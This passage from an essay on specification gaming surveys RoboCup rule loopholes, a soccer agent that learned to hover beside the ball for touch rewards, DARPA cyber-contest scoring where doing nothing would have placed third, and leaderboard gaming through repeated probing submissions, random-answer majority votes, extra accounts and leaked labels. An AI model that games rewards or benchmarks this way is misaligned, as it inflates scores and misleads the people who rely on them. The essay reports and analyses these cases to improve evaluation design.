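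In its *Middle Size Robot League Rules and Regulations for 2021* (2021), RoboCup asked teams not to search for gaps in the rules and to report any they found to the committee. The Abu Dhabi organisers instead praised teams for finding gaps. RoboCup's request depends on teams' goodwill, and a team can honestly believe that its clever design contributes to robotics rather than exploits a gap.

### A camera that saw in every direction

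In 2005, two-a-side soccer became the main event for the smallest humanoids. The rules required robots to walk on two legs but did not yet require human-like senses. Team Osaka put an omnidirectional camera in its robot's head, giving it a 360-degree view of the field, and won twice in a row.

*RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives* (Baltes, Sadeghnejad et al., 2014) reports that after many discussions, most participants came to favour human-like bodies and sensors. The league banned omnidirectional vision. It also banned active sensors, which measure distance by sending out light or sound, although few teams relied on them. Teams kept using ordinary colour cameras, and two German teams, NimbRo and the Darmstadt Dribblers, won several of the following tournaments.

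The rules allowed the camera, but it didn't bring the robots closer to a match against people, because a human player can't see behind his own head. The camera also may not have won the titles, since Team Osaka's robots walked quickly and steadily too. The account comes partly from a competitor, Sven Behnke, who led NimbRo, which had played Team Osaka in the 2005 final.

### Ready-made robots

When the Humanoid League began in 2002, its committee wanted teams to design their own robots, so it applied a 20% handicap to bought ones. It dropped its handicaps within a few years, once all the robots could play without remote control.

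In 2011 the Korean company Robotis introduced DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid that could walk, kick and get up after a fall out of the box. To qualify for the tournament, a team had to submit a paper and a video of its robot finding the ball, kicking it into the goal and standing up after falls. A team could now buy a robot that already did most of what the video had to show. By 2014, half of the applicants in KidSize, the smallest class, used DARwIn-OP or a robot based on it.

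Teams that had spent years building robots thought it was unfair for others to compete with bought ones, while others argued that only performance should count. The committee compromised by requiring teams with bought robots to explain what they had improved. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) reports that many teams still worked on their own hardware, for example by using two motors at the knee to walk faster. The old handicap would have covered bought robots, but the committee had removed it when it seemed to have no further use.

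### The dribble that opponents could not stop

The best-documented episode comes from the 3D simulation league, where teams of 11 simulated NAO robots play on a field 30 metres long. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes it from the perspective of FC Portugal, the team that caused the problem.

Late in the 2022 tournament, which it won, FC Portugal revealed a way of dribbling that it called a secret weapon. The team had used reinforcement learning to train its robots to run with the ball between their feet at 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second. Only one of its nine rivals reached a higher top speed that year, even without the ball. Any FC Portugal player, including the goalkeeper, could run past the whole opposing team and score, and defenders could hardly stop it without fouling.

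For 2023, the technical committee made it a foul for a player to stay within 12 cm of the ball for more than 5 seconds if no opponent was closer than 75 cm. A robot using the old dribble could still have covered 6 or 7 metres before committing a foul, released the ball and started again. FC Portugal instead retrained the dribble with a reward that fell to zero whenever the ball came within 11.5 cm of the robot. The team also narrowed the robot's stance, because a wide one was more likely to trigger the foul.

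FC Portugal's new dribble averaged 0.71 metres per second, about half the old speed and no faster than the team's ordinary walk. The rule also made the team's Push, a skill for keeping the ball in a crowd, unusable, and the team had no time to retrain it. FC Portugal still won in 2023, so its success did not depend entirely on the tactic.

This is unusually good evidence that a rule shaped behaviour, because the same team trained the same skill before and after the change, and Abreu and colleagues attribute the loss of speed to the need to keep the ball further away. The simulator also began sending visual data more often in 2023, but that should have helped the robots, not slowed them down.

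It is debatable whether the original dribble was specification gaming, since close control of the ball is a real football skill and FIFA's rules set no such time limit on it. The committee wanted both sides to have a chance to win the ball, so it moved the rules slightly away from those of the match planned for 2050. The Humanoid League had made a similar choice when it replaced free kicks, which slowed the game, with 30-second removals of players, similar to penalties in ice hockey.

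### Limits on dribblers, pushing and feet

Small Size robots may carry a dribbler, a device that spins the ball to keep it against the robot. In *Mechatronic Design of a Dribbling System for RoboCup Small Size Robot* (2019), the team that won the league's top division in 2018 called its new dribbler the crucial part of its improvements.

The 2022 rules allow such a device only if another robot can still take the ball away. At least 80% of the ball, seen from above, must stay outside the robot's outline. A robot may not dribble further than 1 metre without letting go of the ball, but it can cover long distances by repeatedly knocking the ball ahead and catching up with it, as human players do.

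Under the same rules, a robot commits a pushing foul if it drives an opponent backwards while the two are in contact with each other or the ball. A collision counts as a crash if the referee software measures a difference of more than 1.5 metres per second between the two robots' velocities along the line that joins them. The faster robot is at fault, or both are if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres per second.

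Sony's engineers could not find a formula for assigning blame that racing stewards would accept. The Small Size League's formula is simple enough for a computer to apply, but it would blame a fast robot even if a slower one had cut across its path. A human referee can overrule the software.

After every third foul, a team loses one robot for two minutes of playing time in a ten-minute match. Play continues after the first two crashes, but a goal does not count if the scoring team committed a foul of this kind in the previous two seconds, so a team gains little by ramming a defender just before a shot.

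In the Humanoid League, the rules also limit the robot's body. Atkeson and colleagues had noted that teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge could have made their robots steadier with bigger feet. RoboCup Humanoid League's *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game 2023/2024* (2024) closed off that option with a formula, in which H is the height of the robot's centre of mass:

foot area ≤ (2.2 × H)² / 32

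If H is 40 cm, each foot can cover at most 242 square centimetres, for example 22 cm by 11 cm. The maximum length for feet of this shape is proportional to H, so a rigid robot with its weight centred over the largest permitted feet will topple forward at a lean of about 15 degrees, however tall it is. A team that lowers the centre of mass to gain stability must also shrink the feet if they were already at the limit.

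Other clauses require a robot's legs to be between 35% and 70% of its height and its greatest reach to be less than 1.5 times its height. Neither these limits nor the Small Size rules on dribbling and pushing mention a robot that prompted them. Some of these rules may have been precautions.

### The agent that stayed beside the ball

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) retells a well-known story about robot soccer that involves a different kind of flaw. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer agent for touching the ball, because possession helps a team win. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly.

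This was reward hacking, but the flaw was in the team's training reward, not in RoboCup's rules. If a goal earns 1 point in training and a touch earns 0.01, an agent that touches the ball once a second for five minutes earns as much as it would for three goals. Touching the ball earns nothing in a match, so a team that entered such an agent would lose.

Extra rewards for useful steps are common in reinforcement learning, because a beginner almost never scores and so learns little from goals alone. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this technique to rewards that do not have the following form:

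F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ measures how promising a situation is, for example by how close the ball is to the opponent's goal. The agent moves from situation s to situation s′, and γ is a discount on future rewards. If γ is 1, an agent that moves the ball forward and then back gains nothing overall, because the second step cancels the first. Rewards for each touch don't cancel in this way. GT Sophy's passing term also relied on this kind of cancellation.

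*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a safer training score, used for the 1998 tournament. Andre and Teller evolved their players with genetic programming, which scores a population of programs, then mutates and recombines the better ones. A player could gain at most a thousandth of a point for getting near the ball and a hundredth for kicking it, compared with one point for a goal and more for a win. Once a team had learned to score, the smaller rewards hardly mattered. The paper does not mention the ball-touching agent, so it is unclear whether that failure led to this design.

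The score also affected how much risk was worthwhile, because the gap between a win and a draw was twice the gap between a draw and a loss. Leaving goals aside, a team that is level should therefore gamble if its chance of winning exceeds one in three, as in a human league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw. In the tournament, Darwin United had one win, one loss and one draw, and 17 teams finished above it. It drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap that had evolved in practice matches against the 1997 champions.

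Designers still guard against the same kind of failure. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a robot trained on a simulated RoboCup field with a reward for sending the ball quickly towards the goal. The reward is capped to stop the agent from exploiting it by kicking the ball excessively fast.

### What makes repair possible

RoboCup's leagues play every year, with national and regional tournaments in between. The rules committee can therefore review a winning tactic before it wins another title, but an annual revision, unlike a ruling made during a contest, comes too late to help the teams that lost to it. DARPA held only two desert races, so it had fewer chances to revise its rules between events.

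Publication also helps. Humanoid teams must submit a description of their work to qualify, and the league archives it. In the Standard Platform League, B-Human, one of the strongest teams, releases its code each year. Many other teams build on that code, which they can run directly because every team has the same robot. Open code can spread an exploit as easily as a good idea, but it also lets the committee and rival teams see how the exploit works.

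Teams compete mainly for trophies and reputation, so they probably lose less by sharing a method than they would in a race for $2 million. They still keep some secrets. FC Portugal hid its dribble until late in the 2022 tournament. It later released its code, including the old dribble, which the new rule had made unusable. It held back some other skills for competitive reasons, but its paper explained how to train them.

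Committees also change rules that nobody has exploited, to keep the problem from becoming too easy. The Humanoid League gradually removed coloured landmarks, extra lighting and differently coloured goals so that robots could not rely on them to navigate. In its Standard Platform rules, RoboCup (2022) limited each team to 1,200 wireless messages a match, down from about 6,000 for five robots under the previous limit of one message per robot per second. A team that exceeds the limit has its score set to zero goals. The committee said it would lower the limit in later years to encourage robots to communicate only when they have something useful to report.

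It is hard to measure whether rule changes make the game more demanding. Gerndt and colleagues found only a weak relationship between rule changes and the number of goals scored. When both goals became yellow in 2013, the researchers expected strikers to score less, but the average number of goals in KidSize barely fell. They suspected that robots had mixed up the two goals and scored enough own goals to offset the drop, but nobody had kept the records needed to check.

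### Soccer tricks and wider uses

Critics argue that teams in a fixed game learn tricks that have little use elsewhere. In 1999, Andre and Teller wrote that it was harder to defend hand-coded solutions to simulated soccer as interesting outside it. They added that human programmers had to learn how the simulator actually worked, not just how it should have worked. Knowledge of a simulator's quirks can win matches but be worthless on a real robot. In 2013, RoboCup's own trustees complained that progress in the leagues had been incremental and called for more radical advances.

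FC Portugal's Sprint-Kick, a narrow skill in which a robot runs fast at the ball from kickoff, produced 38% of the team's goals at RoboCup 2021, but the team finished sixth. Abreu and colleagues compared speeds and final rankings in tournaments from 2008 to 2023 and found that ranking correlated more strongly with average speed (0.81) than with top speed (0.60). Steady movement throughout a match therefore seems to have mattered more than an occasional sprint, although good teams may just be good at everything, including walking.

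Some of the work carries over to other robots. NimbRo developed a way of stepping to avoid a fall after a collision, and other teams worked on springy joints and on cooling motors by evaporation. The University of Pennsylvania's team won the largest humanoid class in 2014 with a modified THOR-OP, a robot built for disaster response and the DARPA Robotics Challenge. These cases show that soccer and other robotics can share methods and machines. We can't tell from them whether soccer was the best way to develop these, since nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without the tournament.

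### The merged league of 2026

In July 2025 the trustees made a much larger change than any committee had. *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (Visser, 2025) announced that international soccer would concentrate on humanoids. The Standard Platform and KidSize leagues were to merge by 2026, and the wheeled and simulated leagues would hold their last international contests in 2027 but could continue at regional events. The 3D simulation league will hold its last world championship four years after it adopted the ball-holding rule.

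The new Humanoid Soccer League had to combine a tradition that forbade teams from changing their robots with one that encouraged them to build their own. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* argued that a single set of rules would allow a more direct comparison of approaches. The technical and executive committees drafted the rules over the winter. On 11 February 2026, Mellmann released a preliminary version for the technical committee and invited teams to comment on the code-sharing site GitHub or in an online chat (Mellmann 2026, *RoboCup 2026 HSL Rules*). Teams could therefore object before the first tournament, which took place in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July.

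RoboCup has also become more open to bought robots since the 20% handicap of 2002. It now offers teams commercial humanoids from Unitree and Booster through a programme that lets existing soccer teams, including those from the simulation leagues, order directly (RoboCup, 2026). This lowers the cost of entry for software specialists, but it may also mean that fewer teams experiment with new robot bodies.

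Early results suggest that experience from the old leagues still helps. B-Human, which had long dominated the Standard Platform League, won two of the new league's divisions at the German Open in March, according to DFKI's *B-Human wins the RoboCup German Open 2026 in the Humanoid Soccer League* (2026). Many of its opponents were also adapting to new rules, so the wins do not show how much of its old software B-Human could reuse.

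In 2026, rule-makers in RoboCupJunior, the branch for school students, were still finding problems that did not come from teams trying to gain an advantage. The *Final 2026 Soccer rules release* warned entrants in the infrared league about bright red parts and lights on their robots, which had never caused trouble when opponents lacked suitable cameras.

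## DARPA's automated cybersecurity contests: when inaction scores well

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge only once, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, so it could not correct a bad rule the following year as RoboCup's committees can. Seven programs competed for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Without human help, each had to find and repair flaws in unfamiliar software while keeping it running. One of the finalist teams later calculated that an entry that did nothing would have come third.

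The final lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. All the teams started with copies of the same small network services, and the organisers had planted at least one flaw in every service. About 15 services were in play at a time, and 82 over the whole final. In each round, a program could submit a repaired version of a service or an input that proved a flaw in a rival's version.

### Three numbers multiplied together

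The scoring rule's designers explained it in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). Each service earned a score in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the team's version failed functional tests or used more memory or processing time than the original, although the first 5% of extra use carried no penalty. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival proved a flaw in the team's version during that round. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one-sixth for each of the six rivals whose version the team proved flawed.

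A perfect round earned 400 points per service. A team that left a service alone and attacked nobody got 200 points, or 100 if a rival successfully attacked it.

Repairing a service took it offline for the round in which the new version replaced the old one, so its availability and its whole score for that round were zero. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate the real effects of downtime and to stop teams from relying on constant replacement as a defence.

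Suppose a team has 15 services, rivals can break three of them in every round, and the team attacks nobody. The table shows what the team scores with different repairs, assuming the repairs stop the attacks.

| Choice | Score in the replacement round | Score in each later round | Later rounds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nothing | 2,700 | 2,700 | – |
| Replace the three broken services | 2,400 | 3,000 | 1 |
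| Replace all 15 | 0 | 3,000 | 9 |
| Replace all 15, with availability falling to 0.95 | 0 | 2,850 | 18 |

Services in the final stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so the last option would usually lose points. Repairing only the three broken services is best, but a team has to know which ones they are. The organisers told teams when their services crashed, but a crash did not reliably mean that an attack had succeeded.

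### The entry that did nothing

The do-nothing calculation comes from Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose program was called Mechanical Phish. The team expected rivals to break about 70% of the services, based on how many programs had been made to crash in the qualifying event, so it set Mechanical Phish to repair every service early (Team Shellphish, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services.

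Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points to downtime. It also had to withdraw 17 of its 78 repairs, because 10 broke the service and 7 slowed it too much. In the third round it scored 850 points, while an idle entry would have earned 2,600 from the same 14 services.

After the contest, Shellphish recalculated its score under other strategies.

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair each service after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
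| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Repair everything early (the actual strategy) | 254,452 | 3rd |

Shellphish assumed that once an attack on a service had worked against any team, it would also have worked against the do-nothing entry in that round and every later one. This probably overstates the damage. But the calculation also leaves out any attacks that teams might have held back because every opponent had already repaired the flaw. Shellphish thought there were few such attacks, since the winning program had repaired only 10 services.

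A separate calculation from DARPA's data, in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), also put an idle entry in third place, with 258,500 points. fuzyll, a blogger who had played a small part in one team's early work, counted an idle service as broken only in rounds when an attack on it worked against at least one team. Both calculations appear to leave the rivals' scores unchanged, although rivals would have earned some extra points because an idle opponent is easier to attack. The fourth-placed team had 251,759 points, so the idle entry's place is less certain than its approximate score.

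Repairing every service could score better than doing nothing, but only if the repairs had almost no side effects. An idle entry would have earned 284,400 points if no attacks had succeeded, so fuzyll's figure implies that attacks reduced its score in about 18% of cases, counting each service in each round separately. A team that repaired all 82 services immediately and perfectly, losing one round on each, would have scored about 268,000 without attacking anyone, which is more than the idle entry scored. If those repairs had reduced availability by 5%, the team would have scored about 254,600, which is less than the idle entry.

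### Was the rule at fault?

An idle entry would have scored zero in the 2015 qualifying event, because the organisers tested each program against their own attacks and gave no points unless a team's version blocked at least one. They dropped these attacks for the final because teams would keep changing their software, and a fixed attack would probably stop working after the first round. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping the attacks might have given teams more reason to repair their software.

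Without those attacks, the security score depended on how good the other finalists were at attacking. A flawed service that nobody had exploited earned the same 200 points as a perfectly repaired one. All the services were flawed, but most of the flaws never lost a team any points.

In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), Iannacone and Bridges of Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the episode to warn that reducing security to a single number can reward undesirable behaviour. They also suggested that the result might be accurate, because automatic repair may have disrupted services too much to be worthwhile at the time. fuzyll also defended the design and blamed the difficulty of the problem and the immaturity of the systems.

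That defence is partly reasonable, because companies do delay repairs that might break something important. But a company that knew a service was flawed would not consider it safe just because six early prototypes had failed to break it. The final could show only whether repairs were worthwhile against those opponents, not against better ones.

No finalist deliberately entered an idle program, so nobody fully exploited the do-nothing loophole, but teams did exploit a smaller one. The organisers wanted precise repairs of particular flaws, so the availability score penalised general-purpose defences, which usually need more memory and time. The services were so small that even a slight increase in either could look large, so the organisers padded each one with unnecessary data and a calculation on that data. Teams learned that they could delete the padding and use the freed memory and time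 for general defences. This was specification gaming by the definition used earlier, although the defences may still have made the services safer.

### How the winner handled the trade-off

ForAllSecure's Mayhem won with 270,042 points. David Brumley, the company's chief executive, described Mayhem's approach in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). If a repair added 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the original, flawed program unless it detected signs of an attack on that program.

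Mayhem also spent most of the second half of the final offline because of a bug. Adding up the rounds in fuzyll's table puts it about 11,800 points ahead of the hypothetical idle entry after 50 rounds and about 11,500 ahead at the end. It therefore gained its whole lead in the first half, when it proved flaws in 10 services, and then scored almost the same as an idle program would have. An entry that never attacked would have lacked that early lead, so Mayhem's win does not show that restraint alone was enough.

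In interviews after the event, teams told the organisers that the round lost under the downtime rule had led some of them to postpone repairs and to avoid replacing a service more than once. Sony saw a similar effect when a higher flat penalty for collisions made GT Sophy drive timidly.

Uncertainty about the penalty also made teams cautious. DARPA did not publish the exact performance formula before the final, partly to stop teams from gaming it. Most teams avoided network filters, a permitted defence, because they could not predict how much a filter would lower their availability. Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy created too much ambiguity and led some teams to misjudge what the organisers were measuring.

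### Points in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to large language models. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), published during the final, lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

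Under AIxCC's official scoring guide (2025), entries earned points for each piece of work instead of for keeping a service running, so an idle entry would have scored zero.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 2, falling to 1 |
| Repair | 6, falling to 3 |
| Correct verdict on a report of a suspected flaw | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle linking a proof, a repair or a report | up to 7, or the same sum deducted if a link is wrong |

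The organisers tested every repair against their own proofs and those from all the teams. A team could therefore no longer earn points for leaving a flaw in place just because its rivals had missed it.

Points for proofs, repairs and verdicts fell steadily with time, because each score was multiplied by 0.5 + t/2, where t is the fraction of the available time remaining. A bundle was worth half the combined value of its proof and repair, plus up to 3 points for linking them correctly to one of the organisers' reports.

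Finally, the organisers multiplied a team's total on each software project by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the fraction of the team's counted submissions on that project that were accurate. Duplicate repairs and repairs that fixed no known flaw counted as inaccurate. A repair that failed the software's functional tests earned no points but did not affect r, because programmers normally revise a repair after such a failure.

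In the 2016 final, failed attacks carried no penalty, and a few teams kept sending generic ones when they had nothing better. The new factor heavily penalised large numbers of bad guesses but barely penalised an occasional error. A team lost 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 41% at 20%.

For example, a team that proves a flaw exists, repairs it and links the two halfway through the available time earns 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9 points. If it also submits three useless repairs, its accuracy falls to 50% and its score to 8.4. With 12 useless repairs, its score falls to 5.3.

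If the team has made no mistakes, a failed repair for another flaw in the same project would lower its score by only about 0.04 points. A correct one is worth 4.5 points, so the repair is worth submitting even if it has a 1% chance of being right. After 12 errors, the chance would need to be about 6%. The rule therefore penalized gambling only lightly until a team was very inaccurate.

### Cautious and aggressive finalists

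Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the official database, the finalists' code and discussions with all seven teams. The table shows the five highest-scoring teams. The final scores already include the penalties.

| Team | Repair accuracy | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
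| Theori | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, scored 105.0 and 9.6, with penalties of 0.3 and 1.1.

Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted repairs for suspected flaws they could not prove. This could earn points for flaws that were easy to spot but hard to demonstrate, but it was riskier, and these three teams received the largest penalties. All three tried to limit the risk. Theori, for example, waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a repair and considered how well its earlier repairs had done.

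Zhang and colleagues attributed Theori's penalty to its aggressive strategy. Without the penalties, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, taking second place instead of third, which was worth $1.5 million more. But the invalid repairs from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two projects. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because the systems produced many repairs in parallel without removing enough of the duplicates. If so, much of the penalty came from inadequate filtering of duplicates rather than a deliberate decision to accept more risk.

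Shellphish was far more cautious than in 2016. Its new system tested each repaired program for another five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting, so it could choose the smallest set of repairs that covered the known flaws. It had the smallest penalty but finished fifth. Its caution may have lost it some points, since repairs were worth less over time, but it also had technical problems, including a wrongly set budget for its language models. Team Atlanta won with a penalty almost as small, so a team could be accurate and still score well.

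Taking risks worked better when teams judged the organisers' 13 reports of suspected flaws, five of which were false. Trail of Bits confirmed a report only if it matched a flaw its system had already proved. It gave only one verdict, which was correct, and earned 1 point. The 42-b3yond-6ug system used a language model to judge each report, got 10 of the 13 right and earned 9.7. A wrong verdict lowered the accuracy factor but carried no separate deduction, so answering was usually better than staying silent.

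Bundles did carry a penalty for errors, and teams were more careful with them. They mostly linked a repair to the proof they had developed it from, and 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. Seven of the other eight were wrong because the repair itself had failed.

### When a low score does not mean a weak system

Zhang and colleagues warned that a low score in the final might reflect a lack of capability, an outage or a choice of strategy, and that the available records were not enough to tell which. They found that stability explained most of the gap between teams. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but each nearly stopped scoring about halfway through. A likely cause was Wireshark, a large program that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled for testing. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on its main scheduling computer and never recovered.

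A team's total score can be a misleading measure of how well it finds flaws. The 42-b3yond-6ug team earned 70.1 points for proving flaws, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. But it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its submission software, and it finished sixth. Shellphish ranked higher, although it earned only 47.8 points for proofs.

In the 2015 qualifying event for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, Trail of Bits' system found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs and rewrote 94. It placed ninth and missed the final because of what the company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) called a "fatal flaw".

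Members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse contributed to *SoK*, as did the organisers, so it is an insiders' account. Blaming outages also makes the losing teams look better. However, the record of when each team scored supports this explanation and makes Team Atlanta's victory look less purely technical. In its own account of the final, Team Atlanta described balancing innovation with stability as its greatest challenge.

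After the contest, Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the work required advanced methods. Standard automated testing under laboratory conditions found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and two general-purpose repair tools fixed 31 and 33 of them. A system that reliably applied such ordinary methods would have ranked in the top three. This suggests that the lower-placed teams' scores are poor estimates of what their methods could do.

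An automatic score can also be too high. When experts checked the repairs from the general-purpose tools by hand, they rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other, even though all had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the software did.

Even without outages, small measurement errors can affect a ranking. In 2016, Shellphish compared the teams' availability scores from the first round of each service. These should have been identical because no team could have replaced the service yet, but they averaged 0.9985 for the luckiest team and 0.9824 for Shellphish. A 1.6% difference was worth about 4,000 points over the final, more than the gap between third and fourth place. Shellphish had an obvious interest in pointing this out, though it accepted that such errors could not have changed the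 winner.

Whether an outage should count against a system depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a system to run unattended should care that it fills its disk and stops, so the contest score is useful there. But a low score shows only the minimum that the same methods could achieve if better implemented. The scores also become outdated quickly, because the systems relied on 2025 language models, and Zhang and colleagues noted striking advances in the field by early 2026.

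DARPA's headline figure is that the seven finalists together identified 86% of the planted flaws. A user with only one of these systems should expect it to find a smaller share.

Zhang and colleagues recommended that future contests record more of what each system does, so that researchers can later work out why it failed. They also wanted organisers to enter simple systems for comparison. In 2016, the easiest one to enter would have been an idle system. Price and colleagues had considered an idle entry when they designed the scoring, and knew that it would earn as much as a perfect defender if nobody attacked. They could not know in advance how rarely the finalists' attacks would succeed.

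## Machine-learning leaderboards, from ImageNet to Chatbot Arena

Unlike the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, who had one scored final, teams on a machine-learning leaderboard can usually submit an entry, see its score, change something and submit again, sometimes hundreds of times. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a team that submits often enough can rise in the ranking without building a better model.

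### How scores reveal the answers

On a leaderboard that scores yes-or-no predictions on 4,000 test cases, a team can check an answer by changing it and resubmitting. If the team's accuracy rises by 0.025 percentage points, the new answer is right, and if it falls by that much, the old one was. If the score stays the same, that case doesn't count towards the public ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places, which is precise enough for this to work.

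Blum and Hardt describe a faster attack that needs no skill at prediction. The team submits random answers many times and keeps the entries that score at least 50%. Its final entry gives each case the answer that most of the kept entries gave. On average, a kept entry is right on only about 50.6% of the 4,000 cases, but these small advantages add up. After 1,000 random submissions, the final entry should be right on about 61% of them. It would still be right on only half of any other cases, because the team has learned nothing about those.

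In general, the score can be too high by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases. Blum and Hardt tried the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones, and the error in the public score grew rapidly with the number of submissions. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit. Its private test data protect the prize but do not make the public ranking more accurate.

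### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives teams less feedback. It compares each new entry with the team's previous best. If the new error rate is lower by more than a set margin, η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best rate again.

With a margin of 1 percentage point, for example, a team whose best error rate is 20% sees no change after entries with error rates of 19.5%, 20.3% or 35%, so it now learns almost nothing by changing one prediction at a time. An entry with an error rate of 18.2% changes the displayed figure to 18%.

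Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and each new figure must be lower by about η, so the display can change only about 1/η times, however many entries the team submits. This limits how much a team can learn about the test set. Blum and Hardt used the limit to prove that, with high probability, the displayed figure stays close to the true error rate of the team's best entry so far. With a suitable margin, the gap is at most of the order of

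(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap can be on the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 test cases, going from 1,000 submissions to 10,000 more than triples √(k/n) but raises the first expression by only about 5%.

The guarantee covers only a team's best entry, and the Ladder gives no estimate for the others. Blum and Hardt needed this restriction because earlier work showed, under a standard assumption, that no fast algorithm can accurately score every entry once a team has submitted more than about n².

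The margin in the proof could also be several percentage points for a test set of this size, which would hide most real improvements. Blum and Hardt therefore offered a second version that sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old. If only one of the two entries is right on 400 of 4,000 cases, the margin is about half a percentage point. The second version relies on a rule of thumb instead of the proof, but it held up well against the majority-vote attack.

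Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, with a few swaps in the top ten. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the test shows only that the Ladder does little harm. Much of the order at the top was within the noise. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first.

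A team can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account starts fresh. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. Blum and Hardt had proposed a stricter variant that keeps one ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so it doesn't matter who submits.

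### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

A few months after Blum and Hardt's paper, the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a contest for programs that recognise what photographs show, caught a team using multiple accounts. The leading companies were competing over fractions of a percentage point. The Chinese search company Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015).

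Teams could submit to the test server at most twice a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over that period, so this tactic, unlike most of those described so far, broke an explicit rule.

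The organisers explained that a team could gain from this by picking the best of many nearly identical systems, for a small but possibly significant advantage, and by using the test results to decide which methods to develop further. Nearly identical systems tend to fail on the same pictures, so trying 200 of them gains less than 200 independent attempts would. But Baidu's lead over Google was only 0.22 percentage points, so even a small gain could have put it ahead. The organisers did not estimate how much Baidu had gained.

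The ImageNet organizers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked the company not to submit for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, signed an apology that called the extra submissions a mistake. Baidu then dismissed Wu, who denied that the team had broken any rules and called the allegation of cheating baseless, as AIwire (2015) reported.

### Leaked answers and fooled graders

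A submission limit doesn't help if the answers leak to entrants in another way. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe several such leaks on Kaggle, where they worked, although they argue that competitions are the best way to evaluate AI.

In the SETI Breakthrough Listen contest, entrants had to detect artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to recordings from radio telescopes. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and not reset the timestamps, so entrants could predict each file's answer from its timestamp.

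The same contest had a subtler leak. The organisers had matched the average and spread of the added signals to those of the background, but the code that made the signals used 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit ones. The tiny difference in rounding was enough to reveal which recordings contained a signal.

In another contest, teams had to rank AI models' running times in five sets of data. The organisers had shuffled two of the sets with the same random seed, and teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order of one set to the other. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph.

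A private test set can't detect a leak that affects all the data. If timestamps reveal the answers in both the public and private test sets, an entry that relies on them will do well on both and fail only on new recordings. Sculley and colleagues credit Kaggle's large community with finding many of the leaks.

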